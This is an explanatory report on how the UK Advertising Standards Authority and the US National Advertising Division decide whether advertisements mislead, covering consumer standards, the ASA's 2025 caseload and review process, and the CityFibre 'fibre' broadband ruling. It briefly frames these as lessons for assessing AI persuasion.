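# How advertising self-regulators decide what misleads: the UK Advertising Standards Authority, the US National Advertising Division and lessons for judging AI persuasion

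## What it means for an advertisement to mislead, and who decides

In advertising self-regulation, an industry writes rules for its own advertisements and funds a separate body to apply them. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) and the National Advertising Division (NAD) in the United States are two long-established bodies of this kind. Much of their work is deciding whether advertisements mislead, and they usually do this without proof that anyone was deceived.

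Suppose a poster for a kettle says "Boils in 45 seconds." The maker got that time in a laboratory with one cup of water in the kettle. Filled to the line, it needs nearly four minutes. The poster is literally true because it gives no quantity of water, but most people walking past will probably picture the amount they normally boil. The 45 seconds is an express claim, meaning that the wording states it outright. The poster also makes an implied claim, which the audience would take from the ad although nobody wrote it down, that the time holds for an ordinary kettleful. A dispute over this poster would be almost entirely about the implied claim.

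The people who settle such a dispute don't see the poster as a passer-by would. They have read the complaint and the test report and have looked at the poster for far longer, so they have to predict how it would strike someone else. This makes the panels interesting to people who want independent assessors of AI persuasion, meaning the influence of what an AI system says on what a person believes or does. A chatbot's answer can be accurate in every sentence and still leave its reader with a false belief, and an assessor would likewise have to predict how the answer would affect someone else.

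### The imagined reader

The British standard for the consumer whose understanding counts goes back to a German dispute about eggs. A company called Gut Springenheide sold them in packs marked "six-grain – 10 fresh eggs", with a slip inside praising the feed's effect on their quality. The company said the six cereals made up 60% of the feed. The local food office ordered it to remove the description and the slip. An appeal court sided with the office because it thought a significant proportion of consumers would wrongly infer that the hens ate only the six cereals and that the eggs had special characteristics. The company complained that the court had no expert opinion to support this view.

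Germany's Federal Administrative Court then asked the EU's Court of Justice (1998) whether a judge must find out what consumers really expect, by survey if need be, or whether the law supplies an "objectified" purchaser whose expectations a judge can work out alone. It also asked what percentage of consumers must be wrong if real expectations count.

The Court of Justice mostly favoured an objective standard. A national court must consider the presumed expectations of an average consumer who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant ...". In general it should be able to do this without a survey, but it may order one, or an expert's report, if it finds a case particularly difficult. The Court left it to national law to determine what percentage of consumers must be misled. Because the average consumer's expectations are presumed, a judge can apply this legal standard without measuring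 what real consumers think.

Section 246 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, in force since April 2025, keeps the average consumer in UK law, with the same attributes. If a trader conceals information, the law treats the average consumer as not knowing it, even if another source might have supplied it. A kettle maker that hid the one-cup condition could not defend itself by saying that a review site had published it. The Act replaced the Consumer Protection from Unfair Trading Regulations 2008, which the ASA says were the source of most British advertising rules on misleading claims.

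The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), an industry committee, writes those rules, and its CAP Code covers advertising outside broadcasting. The ASA does not enforce the Act, but it takes the Act's tests into account when it applies the Code, according to CAP's *Appendix 1 The DMCCA and the BPRs*. Under CAP's *Misleading Advertising*, the section of the Code on misleading claims, the ASA judges an ad by its likely effect on consumers, not by what the marketer intended, so an honest mistake can breach the Code.

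The American counterpart is the reasonable consumer. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the federal law against deceptive advertising and explained how it interprets that law in a letter to a congressional committee (FTC, 1983). Two commissioners dissented. Under the letter's standard, an ad is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer "acting reasonably in the circumstances" about something that matters to the purchase. The Commission does not have to show that anyone was actually deceived. An advertiser is not responsible for every misreading, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, an example the Commission took from a 1963 decision.

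The two standards would probably give the same answer on most ads, but they differ slightly. The average consumer in the British standard is one typical person. The FTC accepts that an ad may carry several reasonable meanings, holds the seller responsible for any that is false, and treats a practice as deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority" of reasonable consumers. Suppose a third of the passers-by picture a full kettle and the rest a single cup. That third may well be enough under the American wording, but a British panel could, at least in principle, conclude that the average consumer was not among them. Neither standard sets a figure, so much depends on the judgment of whoever applies it.

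Both also adjust the imagined reader to the audience, so an ad aimed at a particular group is judged by how an average or reasonable member of that group would respond. The FTC gives the example of a company marketing a cure to the terminally ill, who may be unusually susceptible to exaggerated promises. The adjustment can also help an advertiser, because a prescription drug ad aimed at doctors is judged by how a better-informed reader would respond. Section 247 of the 2024 Act extends the idea to any group that is particularly vulnerable to a practice in a way the trader could reasonably foresee. The grounds include age, health, credulity and people's circumstances. This rule is humane but difficult to apply, because a panel that already has to imagine someone less attentive than itself must also judge what the average member of a frightened or gullible group would think.

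### From the wording to a verdict

The wording of an express claim largely settles its meaning. In a 2024 ruling that CAP cites as an example in its advice to marketers, the ASA took a retailer's claim that "each item is handmade in Italy" to cover every product on the website, which was false. Implied claims are harder to interpret. The FTC considers the whole ad, how its phrases are placed together and the nature of the claim. Its best example is an old Listerine label, on which "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" came directly before a line recommending the mouthwash for colds and sore throats. The Commission held that placing the two phrases side by side conveyed that Listerine cures colds, although neither phrase stated this.

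The FTC decides case by case whether it can judge an ad's meaning from the ad alone. Often it can, but sometimes it wants expert opinion, consumer testimony or a survey. Even in the Listerine case, the Commission had other evidence of what the label meant. In a case about souvenirs sold in Alaska, its own lawyers argued that buyers would take unmarked craft goods for the handiwork of Alaska Natives. The Commission looked at the goods, found that it could not infer this from their appearance, and dismissed the complaint because nobody had shown what buyers assumed.

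The ASA also judges the overall impression as well as individual claims. In 2024 it ruled against four ads that gave the false impression of a local locksmith or tradesperson. Accurate small print may not correct a false headline because, the FTC reasons, people may read only the headline. Under the CAP Code, a qualification may clarify a claim but may not contradict it. In October 2025 the ASA applied this rule to a course ad that made large income claims and then added that such results were possible but not typical. It held that the caveat contradicted the claims. A footnote to the kettle poster reading "one cup only" would be harder to judge. It might pass as a clarification if people could read it from the pavement, but a panel could also decide that it takes back most of what the headline promised.

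To mislead, a false impression must also be material, which for the FTC means likely to affect what a consumer chooses or does about the product. The Commission presumes that every express claim is material, because a business would hardly pay to advertise something it thought nobody cared about. It presumes the same of claims that significantly involve health or safety. The consumer's preference doesn't have to be wise. If people want a fast kettle, speed is material even if the time saved is trivial. Under the British equivalent, the "transactional decision" test, an ad misleads if it is likely to deceive consumers and cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. CAP defines such decisions broadly enough to include keeping a product or exercising a right under a contract, as well as buying. A few practices, such as fake reviews and false closing-down sales, break the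 Code whether or not they affect anyone's decision.

Neither body would object to the poster's second sentence, about mornings never being the same. Both allow obvious exaggeration, or puffery, because they assume ordinary people do not take it literally. Whether an exaggeration is obvious is a matter of judgment and depends mostly on context. In 2020 the ASA treated "The best since 2004", in a pillowcase ad, as the advertiser's opinion of its own product, which no evidence could prove or disprove. The FTC, however, did not accept "electronic miracle" as puffery when a seller used it to describe a television antenna. The Commission granted that no one would think of water turning into wine. But it found that, alongside the seller's other inflated claims, the phrase would lead people to believe the antenna outperformed others.

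Once a panel has decided that a claim is factual, the advertiser has the burden of supporting it, known as the duty of substantiation. Under rule 3.7 of CAP's *Misleading Advertising*, marketers must hold documentary evidence for their objective claims before the ad appears, and without adequate evidence the ASA may treat the claim as misleading. The FTC imposes a similar duty because most ads that make an objective claim also imply that the advertiser has grounds for it. An advertiser with no grounds has therefore misled people even if the claim later turns out to be true.

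A small panel could hardly work without this rule, which means it seldom has to establish the truth itself. When a company advertised eye drops that it said would change eye colour, the ASA did not have to test them. The company produced no objective evidence, and in 2023 the ASA ruled the claim misleading. But the evidence has to fit the claim as consumers understand it, so the panel must decide what the claim means before it can weigh the evidence. The kettle maker's laboratory report is sound evidence that one cup boils in 45 seconds, but it is irrelevant if the panel decides that consumers take the claim to be about a full kettle. Many disputes that seem to be about science are about how to interpret a sentence.

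### The two bodies

The British advertising industry formed CAP in 1961, and the ASA followed in 1962 as an independent body to administer the first Code, according to CAP's *History of self regulation*. In 1974 an official of the Office of Fair Trading criticised the system for failing to tackle misleading advertising, and the industry responded by introducing a levy. The levy is 0.1% of what advertisers spend on space and airtime. It supplied £11.1 million of the ASA's £12.6 million income in 2025, according to the ASA's *2025 Financial Report*, and digital platforms contributed another £1.0 million. Separate finance boards collect the levy, and the ASA says neither it nor the boards know which advertisers pay. That anonymity is harder to maintain with the platforms. Media agencies collect most of the levy, but about three-quarters of UK advertising spending is now online, and Decision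 Marketing's *Tech giants cough up as ASA seeks funding overhaul* names Google and Meta as the companies providing interim money while an industry taskforce looks for a new funding model. The ASA covers non-broadcast advertising, including companies' own websites and social media, and since 2004 it has also covered television and radio under contract from the communications regulator Ofcom. It handles complaints about harm and offence as well as misleading claims. It cannot fine anyone, but it can refer broadcasters to Ofcom and other persistent offenders to Trading Standards, the local authorities' consumer-law enforcers. The law firm CMS says an adverse ruling may now also be a first step towards action by the Competition and Markets Authority, which can fine a company up to 10% of its group's worldwide turnover.

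The US advertising industry set up NAD in 1971 in response to calls for government regulation. NAD is a unit of BBB National Programs, a non-profit organisation independent of government, and it reviews only national advertising, in any medium, for truth and accuracy. The party bringing a case, called the challenger, is usually a competitor of the advertiser. NAD is not funded by a levy on advertising space. A company that brings a case pays a filing fee based on its revenue, and these fees cover some of the administrative costs. Either side may seek review by the National Advertising Review Board (NARB), though a challenger needs permission. Taking part is voluntary, but if an advertiser refuses, or will not follow NAD's recommendations, NAD refers it to the appropriate government agency, typically the FTC, which decides for itself whether to act.

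In 2025, each body formally decided at most a few hundred cases, although readers of their publicity could easily conclude that both decide thousands a year. NAD closed 143 cases, none of them brought by a consumer, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026). The thousands of decisions it has published span half a century. The ASA resolved 40,119 complaints in 2025, but its *2025 complaints and cases in context* lists only 383 formal investigations, the kind that goes to its 12-member Council for a published ruling. That figure includes cases that closed before the Council ruled.

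## The ASA's 2025 caseload: from 40,119 complaints to 383 formal investigations

If someone who walks past the kettle poster complains to the ASA, the complaint will probably never reach the Council. The ASA's staff, known as the Executive, sort complaints as they arrive and settle most of them, and the Council sees only those they refer to it. The ASA's *Non-broadcast Complaint Handling Procedures*, last revised in May 2026, set out the rules for this. Their target times are the same as those for the 2025 cases.

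### The route of a complaint

Complaining to the ASA is free. The complainant sends in the ad, usually within three months of its last appearance, and should make no more than three points about it. If there are more and the case becomes a formal investigation, staff choose the three they think most important. A competitor of the advertiser has to let the ASA name it, and normally has to write to the advertiser first and allow five working days for a proper answer. Staff can also open a case without a complaint.

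Staff first check whether the CAP Code covers the material. If it doesn't, they aim to close the case within ten working days and, where they can, refer the complaint to a more suitable body. The Code covers posters, so staff would then ask whether this one appears to break it. If they think it doesn't, or that further action would be disproportionate, they close the complaint as "no additional investigation", with a target of 15 working days. Someone who complained online gets an automatic reference number and usually hears nothing more.

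Sometimes staff want the Council itself to decide not to investigate. The target is then 20 working days, and the ASA writes to both sides afterwards. The Council decided not to investigate a Telegraph poster about whether "athletes born as men" should be "muscling in on women's sport". The Council accepted that the poster would cause serious offence but gave more weight to freedom of expression, according to the ASA's *2025 Independent Reviewer's report*.

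If an ad appears to have broken the Code, staff apply the ASA's prioritisation principles. They consider the harm the ad has done or might do, the risk of acting against the risk of doing nothing, the difference intervening would make, and how much effort the problem deserves. The kettle poster would probably be a fairly low priority. Waiting four minutes for tea does a buyer little harm, although the claim may also have persuaded some people to pay more for a kettle.

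For a minor problem, staff may send the advertiser an Advice Notice explaining what seems to be wrong and how to fix it. They don't ask the advertiser to promise anything, and the target is 25 working days. Otherwise they often prefer an informal investigation, with a target of 35 working days. They ask the kettle maker to change or withdraw the poster, and if it agrees, they close the case and publish the company's name without a ruling. This gets the poster removed quickly, but without anyone deciding what it meant. The kettle maker may have thought its claim was fair and agreed only because replacing the poster cost less than defending it.

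A formal investigation is more likely if the complaints are serious or numerous, if the advertiser has a record of not complying, or if the ASA needs a ruling to settle its policy on an issue. The ASA aims to complete a standard case about harm or offence within 60 working days and everything else, including cases about misleading claims, within 115 (23 weeks). The ad can normally keep running during the investigation. The ASA may direct an advertiser to suspend it before the ruling only in exceptional circumstances, mainly where the public is likely to come to harm.

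The formal process is entirely in writing. Staff send the advertiser a summary of the complaint and ask for a full reply, with all the supporting evidence, within seven working days. In this first letter they may also say whether they expect the complaint to succeed. The ASA's *Updates to complaint handling procedures* says the 2026 version of the procedures is the first to explain this practice. Staff then draft a recommendation and send it to the advertiser and the main complainant, who normally have five working days to comment. Neither side may add new evidence at this point unless it could not reasonably have foreseen that the evidence would matter.

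The recommendation then goes to the Council, which may accept it, decide otherwise or ask for more investigation. There are no oral hearings. The ASA usually publishes the ruling within 14 days of the decision and keeps it on its website for five years.

### Where the cases ended

The ASA resolved 40,119 complaints in 2025, which concerned 25,397 cases because several people often complain about the same ad. The case counts and turnaround figures in the table come from the ASA's *2025 Complaints and Cases by Media*, and the average costs come from its *Performance against our 2025 objectives*.

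| Outcome | Cases | Share of cases | Target (working days) | On time, non-broadcast | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not investigated | 22,220 | 87.5% | 10, 15 or 20 | 89% | £62 |
| Informal investigation | 2,794 | 11.0% | 25 or 35 | 87% | £325 |
| Formal investigation | 383 | 1.5% | 60 or 115 | 89% | £1,227 |

The ASA does not report a separate count of Advice Notices. It probably includes them in informal investigations, because it lists their 25-day target beside the 35-day target for that category.

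The ASA aims to finish 80% of cases on time and did so in five of six categories, counting broadcast and non-broadcast separately. The sixth, a broadcast category, reached 75%. This was apparently formal investigations, of which there were only 38. An investigation of a misleading claim can last more than five months and still be on time. The ASA evidently thinks the process is too slow, since one of its objectives for 2025 was to finish reviewing ways to speed up formal investigations. It now uses AI tools to help with these investigations, according to the ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025*.

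Television ads drew 15,137 complaints in about 3,840 cases, nearly four per case, while online ads drew 20,728 in about 18,077, just over one per case. The ASA investigated 15% of non-broadcast cases, formally or informally, but less than 2% of broadcast ones.

Part of the reason is probably that a clearance body, Clearcast, checks ads for most major television channels before transmission. The ASA's *Broadcast Complaint Handling Procedures* describes its role. The subject matter differs too. Misleading claims made up 70% of the issues in non-broadcast cases but only 37% in broadcast ones, where offence and harm were much more common.

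### What a 90% uphold rate means

The Council upheld complaints at least in part in 279 of the 383 formal investigations (73%) and rejected them in 30 (8%). The remaining 74 (19%) are listed as withdrawn and ended without a verdict. Among the 309 cases with a verdict, the uphold rate was 90%.

Staff filter cases heavily before they reach the Council, so that 90% is not evidence that the Council is accurate or that it is biased against advertisers. They have already closed the complaints that seemed to them to have no merit and settled most of the rest by agreement. Of the 298 rulings the ASA published in 2025, 68 came from cases that its own data science team had identified, and the team was presumably looking for ads that broke the rules. The duty of substantiation probably raises the rate too, since an advertiser with no evidence will usually lose.

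The 90% uphold rate doesn't show whether the Council's rulings are correct. A Council that never made a mistake would uphold 90% if 279 of its 309 cases really did break the Code, but so would one that approved whatever its staff recommended, if they recommended upholding nine cases in ten. To tell the two apart, someone would have to compare the rulings with evidence from outside the process, such as what a sample of consumers took the ads to mean. They would also have to check closed complaints, because closing a good complaint is as much an error as upholding a bad one. The 90% covers harm and offence as well as misleading claims, since the ASA does not break its outcomes down by issue.

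The counts offer a little evidence that the number of people complaining does not sway the Council. The 30 cases it rejected had attracted 115 complaints, nearly four each, while the 279 it upheld had attracted 404, or about one and a half each. But a few ads that drew many complaints could account for much of that difference.

### The Council and its papers

It is therefore fair to ask how much the Council adds to the work of its staff. Besides the chair, the former cabinet minister Nicky Morgan, it has 12 members, of whom eight are independent of the advertising industry and four have a background in it. The independent members include a former First Minister of Wales, a former head of the consumer group Which? and a former newspaper editor. One of the industry members, Mark Howe, spent 17 years at Google and played a key part in arranging the deal through which Google helps to fund European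 advertising self-regulators, including the ASA. Industry members serve as individuals, and the ASA has a policy for handling conflicts of interest.

The ASA (2025) asked in its recruitment pack for new members who are "typical consumers" of the media and have reasonable day-to-day contact with the public. The people it has appointed are probably good at weighing evidence, but they include former ministers and company directors, who are not very typical consumers.

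Members also have to work fairly quickly. According to the pack, they meet monthly except in August and review recommendations online every week, which typically takes an established member two to three hours. The Council's 309 verdicts in 2025 averaged about six a week, which leaves 20 to 30 minutes for each before any discussion at a meeting. The actual time is somewhat shorter, because members also review cases that staff propose to close.

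Most of what Council members read is the staff's draft. Staff have already chosen the points to investigate, summarised the arguments on both sides and given reasons for a particular outcome. The advertiser can give the Council its own summary only in exceptional circumstances, and typically in no more than 1,000 words. This must give staff a good deal of influence, but its extent is hard to judge from outside. The ASA publishes the Council's reasons but not its deliberations, and it does not appear to publish how often the Council departs from a draft. Presumably the Council sometimes does, because the ASA warns advertisers to defend an ad fully even when the draft is in their favour, in case the Council disagrees.

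Staff can also consult the Council much earlier. Under paragraph 29 of the procedures, they may ask for an informal preliminary view to guide an investigation, for example on how people are likely to interpret an ad. With the kettle poster, staff could ask whether passers-by would picture a full kettle, then use the answer to decide which test results to request from the maker. Council members may also see the poster more as a passer-by would, since they would not yet have read the company's defence.

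The drawback is that people may be reluctant to abandon an opinion they have already given. The preliminary view does not bind the Council, but the same members later vote on a draft staff have written with that view in mind. If they misread the poster the first time, no one new reviews it under this procedure.

### How 22,383 ads changed with so few rulings

The ASA and CAP also report that their work led advertisers or platforms to amend or remove 22,383 ads in 2025, about 80 for every complaint case the Council upheld. Informal investigations led to action in 2,728 cases, and the Council upheld 279. Together these make about 3,000 cases, so most of the amendments and removals must have another source.

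Much of it comes from CAP's Compliance team, which can act against an ad without a ruling if the breach is "clear-cut". CAP considers a breach clear-cut if an existing ASA ruling applies directly or the rules leave "no reasonable scope for alternative interpretation". The standard example is an ad for a prescription-only medicine, which it is illegal to advertise to the British public. The team only has to establish that the product is a prescription-only medicine and that the ad promotes it to the public, not how the average consumer would understand the ad.

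Even that sometimes takes interpretation, which the Council may have to provide the first time. In July 2025 the ASA published a group of rulings on weight-loss drugs. One concerned an ad by the online pharmacy HealthExpress that showed part of an injection pen and referred to a "once-a-week" treatment. The Council decided that such images, and phrases such as "weight-loss injections", can amount to advertising a prescription-only medicine even if the ad names no product. Staff could then apply the decision to any number of similar ads, including those that the ASA's monitoring software finds.

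The team normally emails the advertiser and gives it up to five working days to change the ad or explain why it is not a clear-cut breach. If the advertiser does neither, the team can ask a platform to take the ad down, and Google, Meta, TikTok and others have volunteered to do so quickly. When a whole trade is breaking a rule, CAP can publish an Enforcement Notice, which explains the relevant rulings and usually gives the trade about four weeks to comply. A company that disagrees with the team can escalate its objection through CAP's managers, but the Council does not vote on it.

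Most of the 22,383 ads were for prescription-only medicines. The ASA counted only 399 for anything else, down 84% on 2024. That figure is hard to reconcile with the roughly 3,000 complaint cases that ended in a change, which can hardly all have been about medicines. The 399 may leave out ads changed through ordinary casework. Even if it does, and none of those cases concerned medicines, counting one ad per case leaves about 19,000 ads, or 85%, for prescription-only medicines.

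The 22,383 figure therefore measures enforcement, and very little of it reflects separate judgments about what consumers would understand. A small staff can apply a rule thousands of times a year if it needs hardly any interpretation. The kettle poster's meaning is in dispute, so it could not be handled this way unless the Council had already ruled on a very similar one.

### When an advertiser refuses

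After an adverse ruling, the ASA asks the advertiser for a written assurance that it will change or withdraw the ad. If the advertiser doesn't provide one, the ASA passes the case to its Compliance team, which typically gives the advertiser only 24 hours to respond. The ASA counted 96% of its formal investigations as enforced in 2025, just short of its 97% target. Its *2024 Objectives & KPIs* puts the 2024 figure at 92%.

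Advertisers who still refuse to comply mostly face publicity and the loss of advertising space. The ASA's *Codes and rulings* pages include a public list of companies that keep making non-compliant claims online, and Ad Alerts, which warn media owners about particular advertisers or types of ad. An offender may also have to submit its posters for checking before they go up. The last step is referral to Trading Standards, which decides independently whether to investigate, as the ASA's *Trading Standards referrals* page explains.

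Losing advertising space matters much more to a company that depends on posters or paid social media than to one that makes its claims on its own website, where no media owner can refuse the ad. In the first half of 2025, 84% of the ads that advertisers or platforms changed or removed were not paid ads, according to the ASA and CAP's *Mid-year report 2025* (2025).

### The Independent Reviewer

An advertiser or complainant who thinks the Council got a case wrong has 21 days to ask the Independent Reviewer to look at it. There are three possible grounds:

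- relevant evidence has become available that the party could not reasonably have supplied during the investigation;
- the Council's decision has a substantial flaw;
- the process that led to the decision had a substantial flaw.

The industry board that collects the ASA's levy appoints and pays the Reviewer. The post takes 12 hours a week and pays £80,000 a year, according to the ASA's *Appointment of Independent Reviewer, Advertising Standards Authority* (2025). The Reviewer may observe Council meetings but takes no part in the discussion. The Council must consider any change the Reviewer recommends but can reject it. A dissatisfied party can then go to court, as the broadband company CityFibre once did.

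Few people use the review process, and the figures for 2024 and 2025 include no reversals. In 2025 the Reviewer received 16 requests. Six were ineligible or withdrawn, and seven went no further than the Reviewer. The other three went back to the Council, which changed the wording of one ruling and had not finished with the other two by the time of the report. In 2024 there were 18 requests, three of which led to reopened investigations.

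That is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem. Rachel Childs, the interim Reviewer for the last part of 2025, says in her report that she applies the tests a court would use in judicial review, asking whether a ruling was irrational or indefensible. She does not substitute her own judgment for the Council's. Two panels could reach opposite conclusions about the kettle poster, and both rulings could pass review if each panel had considered the arguments and given sensible reasons.

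The review can still expose bad reasoning about consumers. The nutrition company Zoe advertised a food supplement with the words "No ultra-processed pills, no shakes, just real food." A professor of nutrition complained that the ad misleadingly implied the product had no ultra-processed ingredients, when it contained inulin extracted from chicory root. The Council upheld the complaint, reasoning that the average consumer would think the claim misleading if they understood how much the inulin had been processed.

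Childs found the ruling substantially flawed because it had not properly described the average consumer's understanding or explained how the ad would materially mislead anyone. The ASA reinvestigated, and the Council upheld the complaint again, this time explaining more fully what the ad would have led "a significant minority of consumers" to expect. The FTC's test uses almost the same words, which suggests that the British standard may be closer to the American one in practice than its reference to a single typical consumer implies.

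Under a provision added in May 2026, the Reviewer may decline a request that meets one of the three grounds if correcting the problem would be highly unlikely to change the outcome much for the person asking. This saves effort, but it could exclude a case like Zoe's, in which the verdict stood and only the reasoning needed correcting. The reasoning is often more useful than the verdict to advertisers working out what they may say.

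### Complaints closed without explanation

The Reviewer can look only at decisions of the Council. Paragraph 60 of the procedures excludes complaints that staff close on their own authority, Advice Notices and informal investigations. The ASA's most common decision is not to investigate, and staff probably closed most of the 22,220 cases that ended this way, though the ASA does not publish how many went to the Council. An online complainant whose case is closed by staff usually gets no reasons and cannot ask for an independent review.

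The ASA defends its approach as proportionate. ASA and CAP's *Our commitment to good regulation* says that around 80% of complaints raise no issue under the Codes, so there is usually no need to contact the advertiser. Staff record closed complaints and use them to identify where problems are developing. The cost figures also support the ASA. At £1,227 each, formal investigations of all 22,220 cases would have cost about £27 million, more than twice its income for the year. Some triage is unavoidable, and writing a reasoned decision on every minor complaint would also leave little time for serious cases.

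But the 80% is the ASA's own assessment, and it does not cover every complaint that staff closed. In 2025 they left 91% of complaints uninvestigated. If 80% raised no issue, roughly one complaint in ten, or about 4,300, raised one and still led to no investigation. Some of these will have gone to the Compliance team as clear-cut breaches. Others may have concerned real but minor problems that staff thought not worth pursuing. That may often be the right decision, but it depends on a judgment about harm, and the ASA does not publish the number of such cases or the reasons for closing them. The law firm Lewis Silkin made a similar point about high-priority cases, commenting that it was not clear how the ASA decides which cases qualify.

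Complainants can also use the ASA's service complaints procedure, which covers staff decisions as well as poor service. In the first half of 2025 the ASA received 54 service complaints and accepted that 13 of them, or 24%, had at least some merit. That proportion is high, but little can be inferred from it about closures in general, because people who file service complaints aren't typical complainants and some of their grievances are unrelated to the outcome. Someone who was never told why their complaint failed would also struggle to challenge the decision. The ASA adds that the Ombudsman Association, of which it is a member, has validated its complaint-handling systems. This offers some reassurance about the systems but doesn't show how often staff misjudge an ad.

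Closing most complaints quickly is proportionate, but the closures should still be checked. An outsider could re-examine a random sample of 200 for £12,400, at the ASA's own average of £62 each. Even at several times that price the review would be cheap, and it would produce an error rate for the decisions that close most of the ASA's cases, a figure the ASA does not currently publish.

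## CityFibre and "fibre" broadband: fixing what consumers understand

In November 2017 the ASA decided that broadband companies could keep advertising a service as "fibre" when the last stretch of line into the customer's home was copper. CityFibre, which builds networks that run optical fibre the whole way, asked the High Court to overturn the decision and lost. Unlike the kettle poster, which used words everybody knows, these ads used a term that most people buying broadband understood only vaguely. The court therefore had to decide whether the law's average consumer understands it just as vaguely.

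### One word for two kinds of line

In *Cityfibre Ltd, R (On the Application Of) v The Advertising Standards Authority*, Mr Justice Murray (2019) began by distinguishing four broadband technologies. The oldest, ADSL, ran entirely over copper telephone wire and averaged about 10 megabits per second (Mbps). Two others used optical fibre only as far as a street cabinet. One of these used telephone wire for the rest of the route, at up to 80 Mbps, and Virgin Media's used coaxial cable, at up to 330 Mbps. Full fibre ran all the way to the building. It could reach 1,000 Mbps, and its speed didn't depend on the distance to the cabinet, but only 1.7% of premises could get it in 2016.

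According to CityFibre, most ads for the part-fibre services just said "fibre". ISPreview's *Cityfibre Lose Case Against "Misleading" Fibre Broadband ISP Ads* (2019) recounts that the ASA had allowed this since 2008. In March 2017 the government said it wanted companies to use the word only for full fibre, and CityFibre sent the ASA a paper asking it to look at the question. The ASA opened a review the next month. CityFibre had money at stake, and its strategy director told the court that full fibre would be viable nationwide only if enough customers came to see that it was better.

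The ASA first checked its own complaints and found hardly any from people who felt misled when they learned that their line was partly copper. This is weak evidence, because people who never learn this wouldn't know to complain.

The ASA also had research commissioned by CityFibre and two other full-fibre companies, Hyperoptic and Gigaclear. ISPreview reported at the time that the research firm, Opinion Leader, ran six focus groups. Participants first rated fibre as a low priority, but considered it important after Opinion Leader had explained its advantages at length. The ASA thought the sample was modest and, more seriously, that the long explanation had primed people to care. It gave even less weight to a poll on the comparison site uSwitch, in which 72.3% of respondents said they felt misled, because the question was leading and the respondents were anonymous visitors to the site. Still,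 it accepted that the focus groups offered some evidence that "fibre" might mislead, and it commissioned its own study from the research firm Define.

### Thirty minutes with an interviewer

Define interviewed 109 people individually in 11 towns and cities across the UK between July and September 2017. Its report, the ASA's *Broadband Fibre Qualitative Research* (2017), includes the recruitment questionnaires and the interviewers' scripts. Everyone interviewed chose or helped choose their household's broadband. About half had recently switched, and the rest were considering switching. Recruiters excluded anyone who worked in a related field and limited the number of technology enthusiasts.

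In the first stage, 30 people gave 90-minute interviews after keeping a diary of their last switch or shopping online for a new package. In the second, 79 people gave 30-minute interviews without preparation, because Define wanted their immediate reactions. The second-stage script controlled what people learned and when:

1. The interviewer spent seven minutes on introductions and the person's broadband at home.
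2. For the next ten minutes the person looked at six ads or websites. The first mentioned fibre. At least one of the others was for a full-fibre service, but the interviewer didn't point this out or raise the subject of fibre.
3. Five minutes on the word itself followed. The interviewer asked what "fibre" meant, whether it meant the same in every ad and whether it made one service more attractive than another.
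4. Only then did the interviewer explain the difference between copper, part-fibre and full-fibre lines, adding that full fibre was available to about 2% of households. The person tried to say which ads were for which service. The interviewer then explained that more fibre generally means a faster and more reliable connection, and asked whether this changed the person's view of the ads.
5. In the last two minutes the person said what mattered most when choosing broadband.

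Before the explanation, people wanted a connection that was reliable, fast enough and reasonably priced, and few cared how it reached the house. About half knew that fibre was a kind of cable that allowed faster speeds, but only seven of the 109 knew the difference between full and part fibre. Most people took the word to mean something like modern, fast broadband. Some thought fibre came through a satellite dish, and Define also recorded a belief that fibre particles travel through the existing cables. People rarely mentioned the word when they described an ad, and some assumed that a BT ad was offering fibre although it never used the term.

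The full-fibre companies' own ads didn't help much. One woman thought a one-gigabit-per-second service was poor value because she mistook the speed for a data allowance and had more than that on her phone.

Define concluded that fibre was not one of people's priorities. But people ignored the word partly because they assumed all the main companies offered the same thing, which is very close to the misunderstanding CityFibre was complaining about. The recruitment questionnaire also complicates the finding. Recruiters for the second stage had to find at least 20 people who ticked "fibre" on a list of factors that had been important to them, so a fair number of people evidently thought fibre mattered once they saw it on a list. The two results can both be true, because ticking a box is easier than naming something unprompted.

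### What people said once they knew

Of the 79 people who heard the explanation, nine didn't understand it and 21 understood it but weren't interested. It made sense to the other 49, and many of them saw for the first time why the type of fibre might matter. But only about a third of participants could then tell the full-fibre ads from the part-fibre ones, and Define suspected some were guessing.

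Many of Define's participants thought back over their last broadband purchase. A woman in Cardiff wondered whether she would have chosen full fibre six months earlier if she had known about it, then decided her current service was fine for now. Nearly everyone reached the same conclusion. Participants imagined that they could get full fibre, but judged it at the prices they had seen. One man was happier paying £40 a month for part fibre than £65 for a faster line when he might not notice the extra speed.

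Some did think the part-fibre companies should be more open. One man called the wording "a wee bit cheeky". Another said it was technically misleading, but that companies had used it for so long that it was too late to change. Define still reported that participants generally did not think the word should change. That finding is less solid because of how the interviews were scripted. Interviewers were supposed to ask about changes to the ads only if the person had already said that the distinction should be clearer, and then to remind them that only 2% of households could get full fibre. In its account of its method, Define describes the question as one it put to participants generally. But if the interviewers followed the script, some of the people who seemed content with the word may never have been asked.

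The ASA's two Councils, one for broadcast and one for non-broadcast ads, met jointly to consider Define's report and a paper from staff. They concluded that the word "fibre", as then used in ads for part-fibre services, was unlikely to mislead consumers. People hardly noticed the word, and those who did mostly took it to mean modern, fast broadband. Part-fibre services fitted that description, at least compared with ADSL. Advertisers still could not call a service "fibre" if it contained none, or imply that a part-fibre service was the most advanced on the market, and their speed claims had to suit the technology. Because people knew so little about broadband, the ASA passed the research to Ofcom for its work on helping customers choose.

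### How much the average consumer knows

CityFibre's barrister, Dinah Rose, argued that the ASA had consulted the wrong people. The law's average consumer is reasonably well informed, and she said nobody who was unaware of the difference between full and part fibre met that description, so most of Define's participants were irrelevant. The ASA had also written in its defence that it looked for an "approximate middle point" among consumers, which she said treated a legal standard as a statistical one. She argued that advertisers have no excuse to misdescribe a product just because most people are ignorant about it.

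Catherine Callaghan, for the ASA, replied that the standard exists to protect real buyers, so a panel has to start from what they are like. She added that consumers who understood the difference would be the least likely to be misled by the word "fibre" alone, since they would know to check which kind it was. This was a problem for CityFibre, whose case depended on consumers who knew enough to care about the difference but still couldn't tell from the ad which service was on offer. But such people do exist, and they probably included most of Define's participants once the difference had been explained to them.

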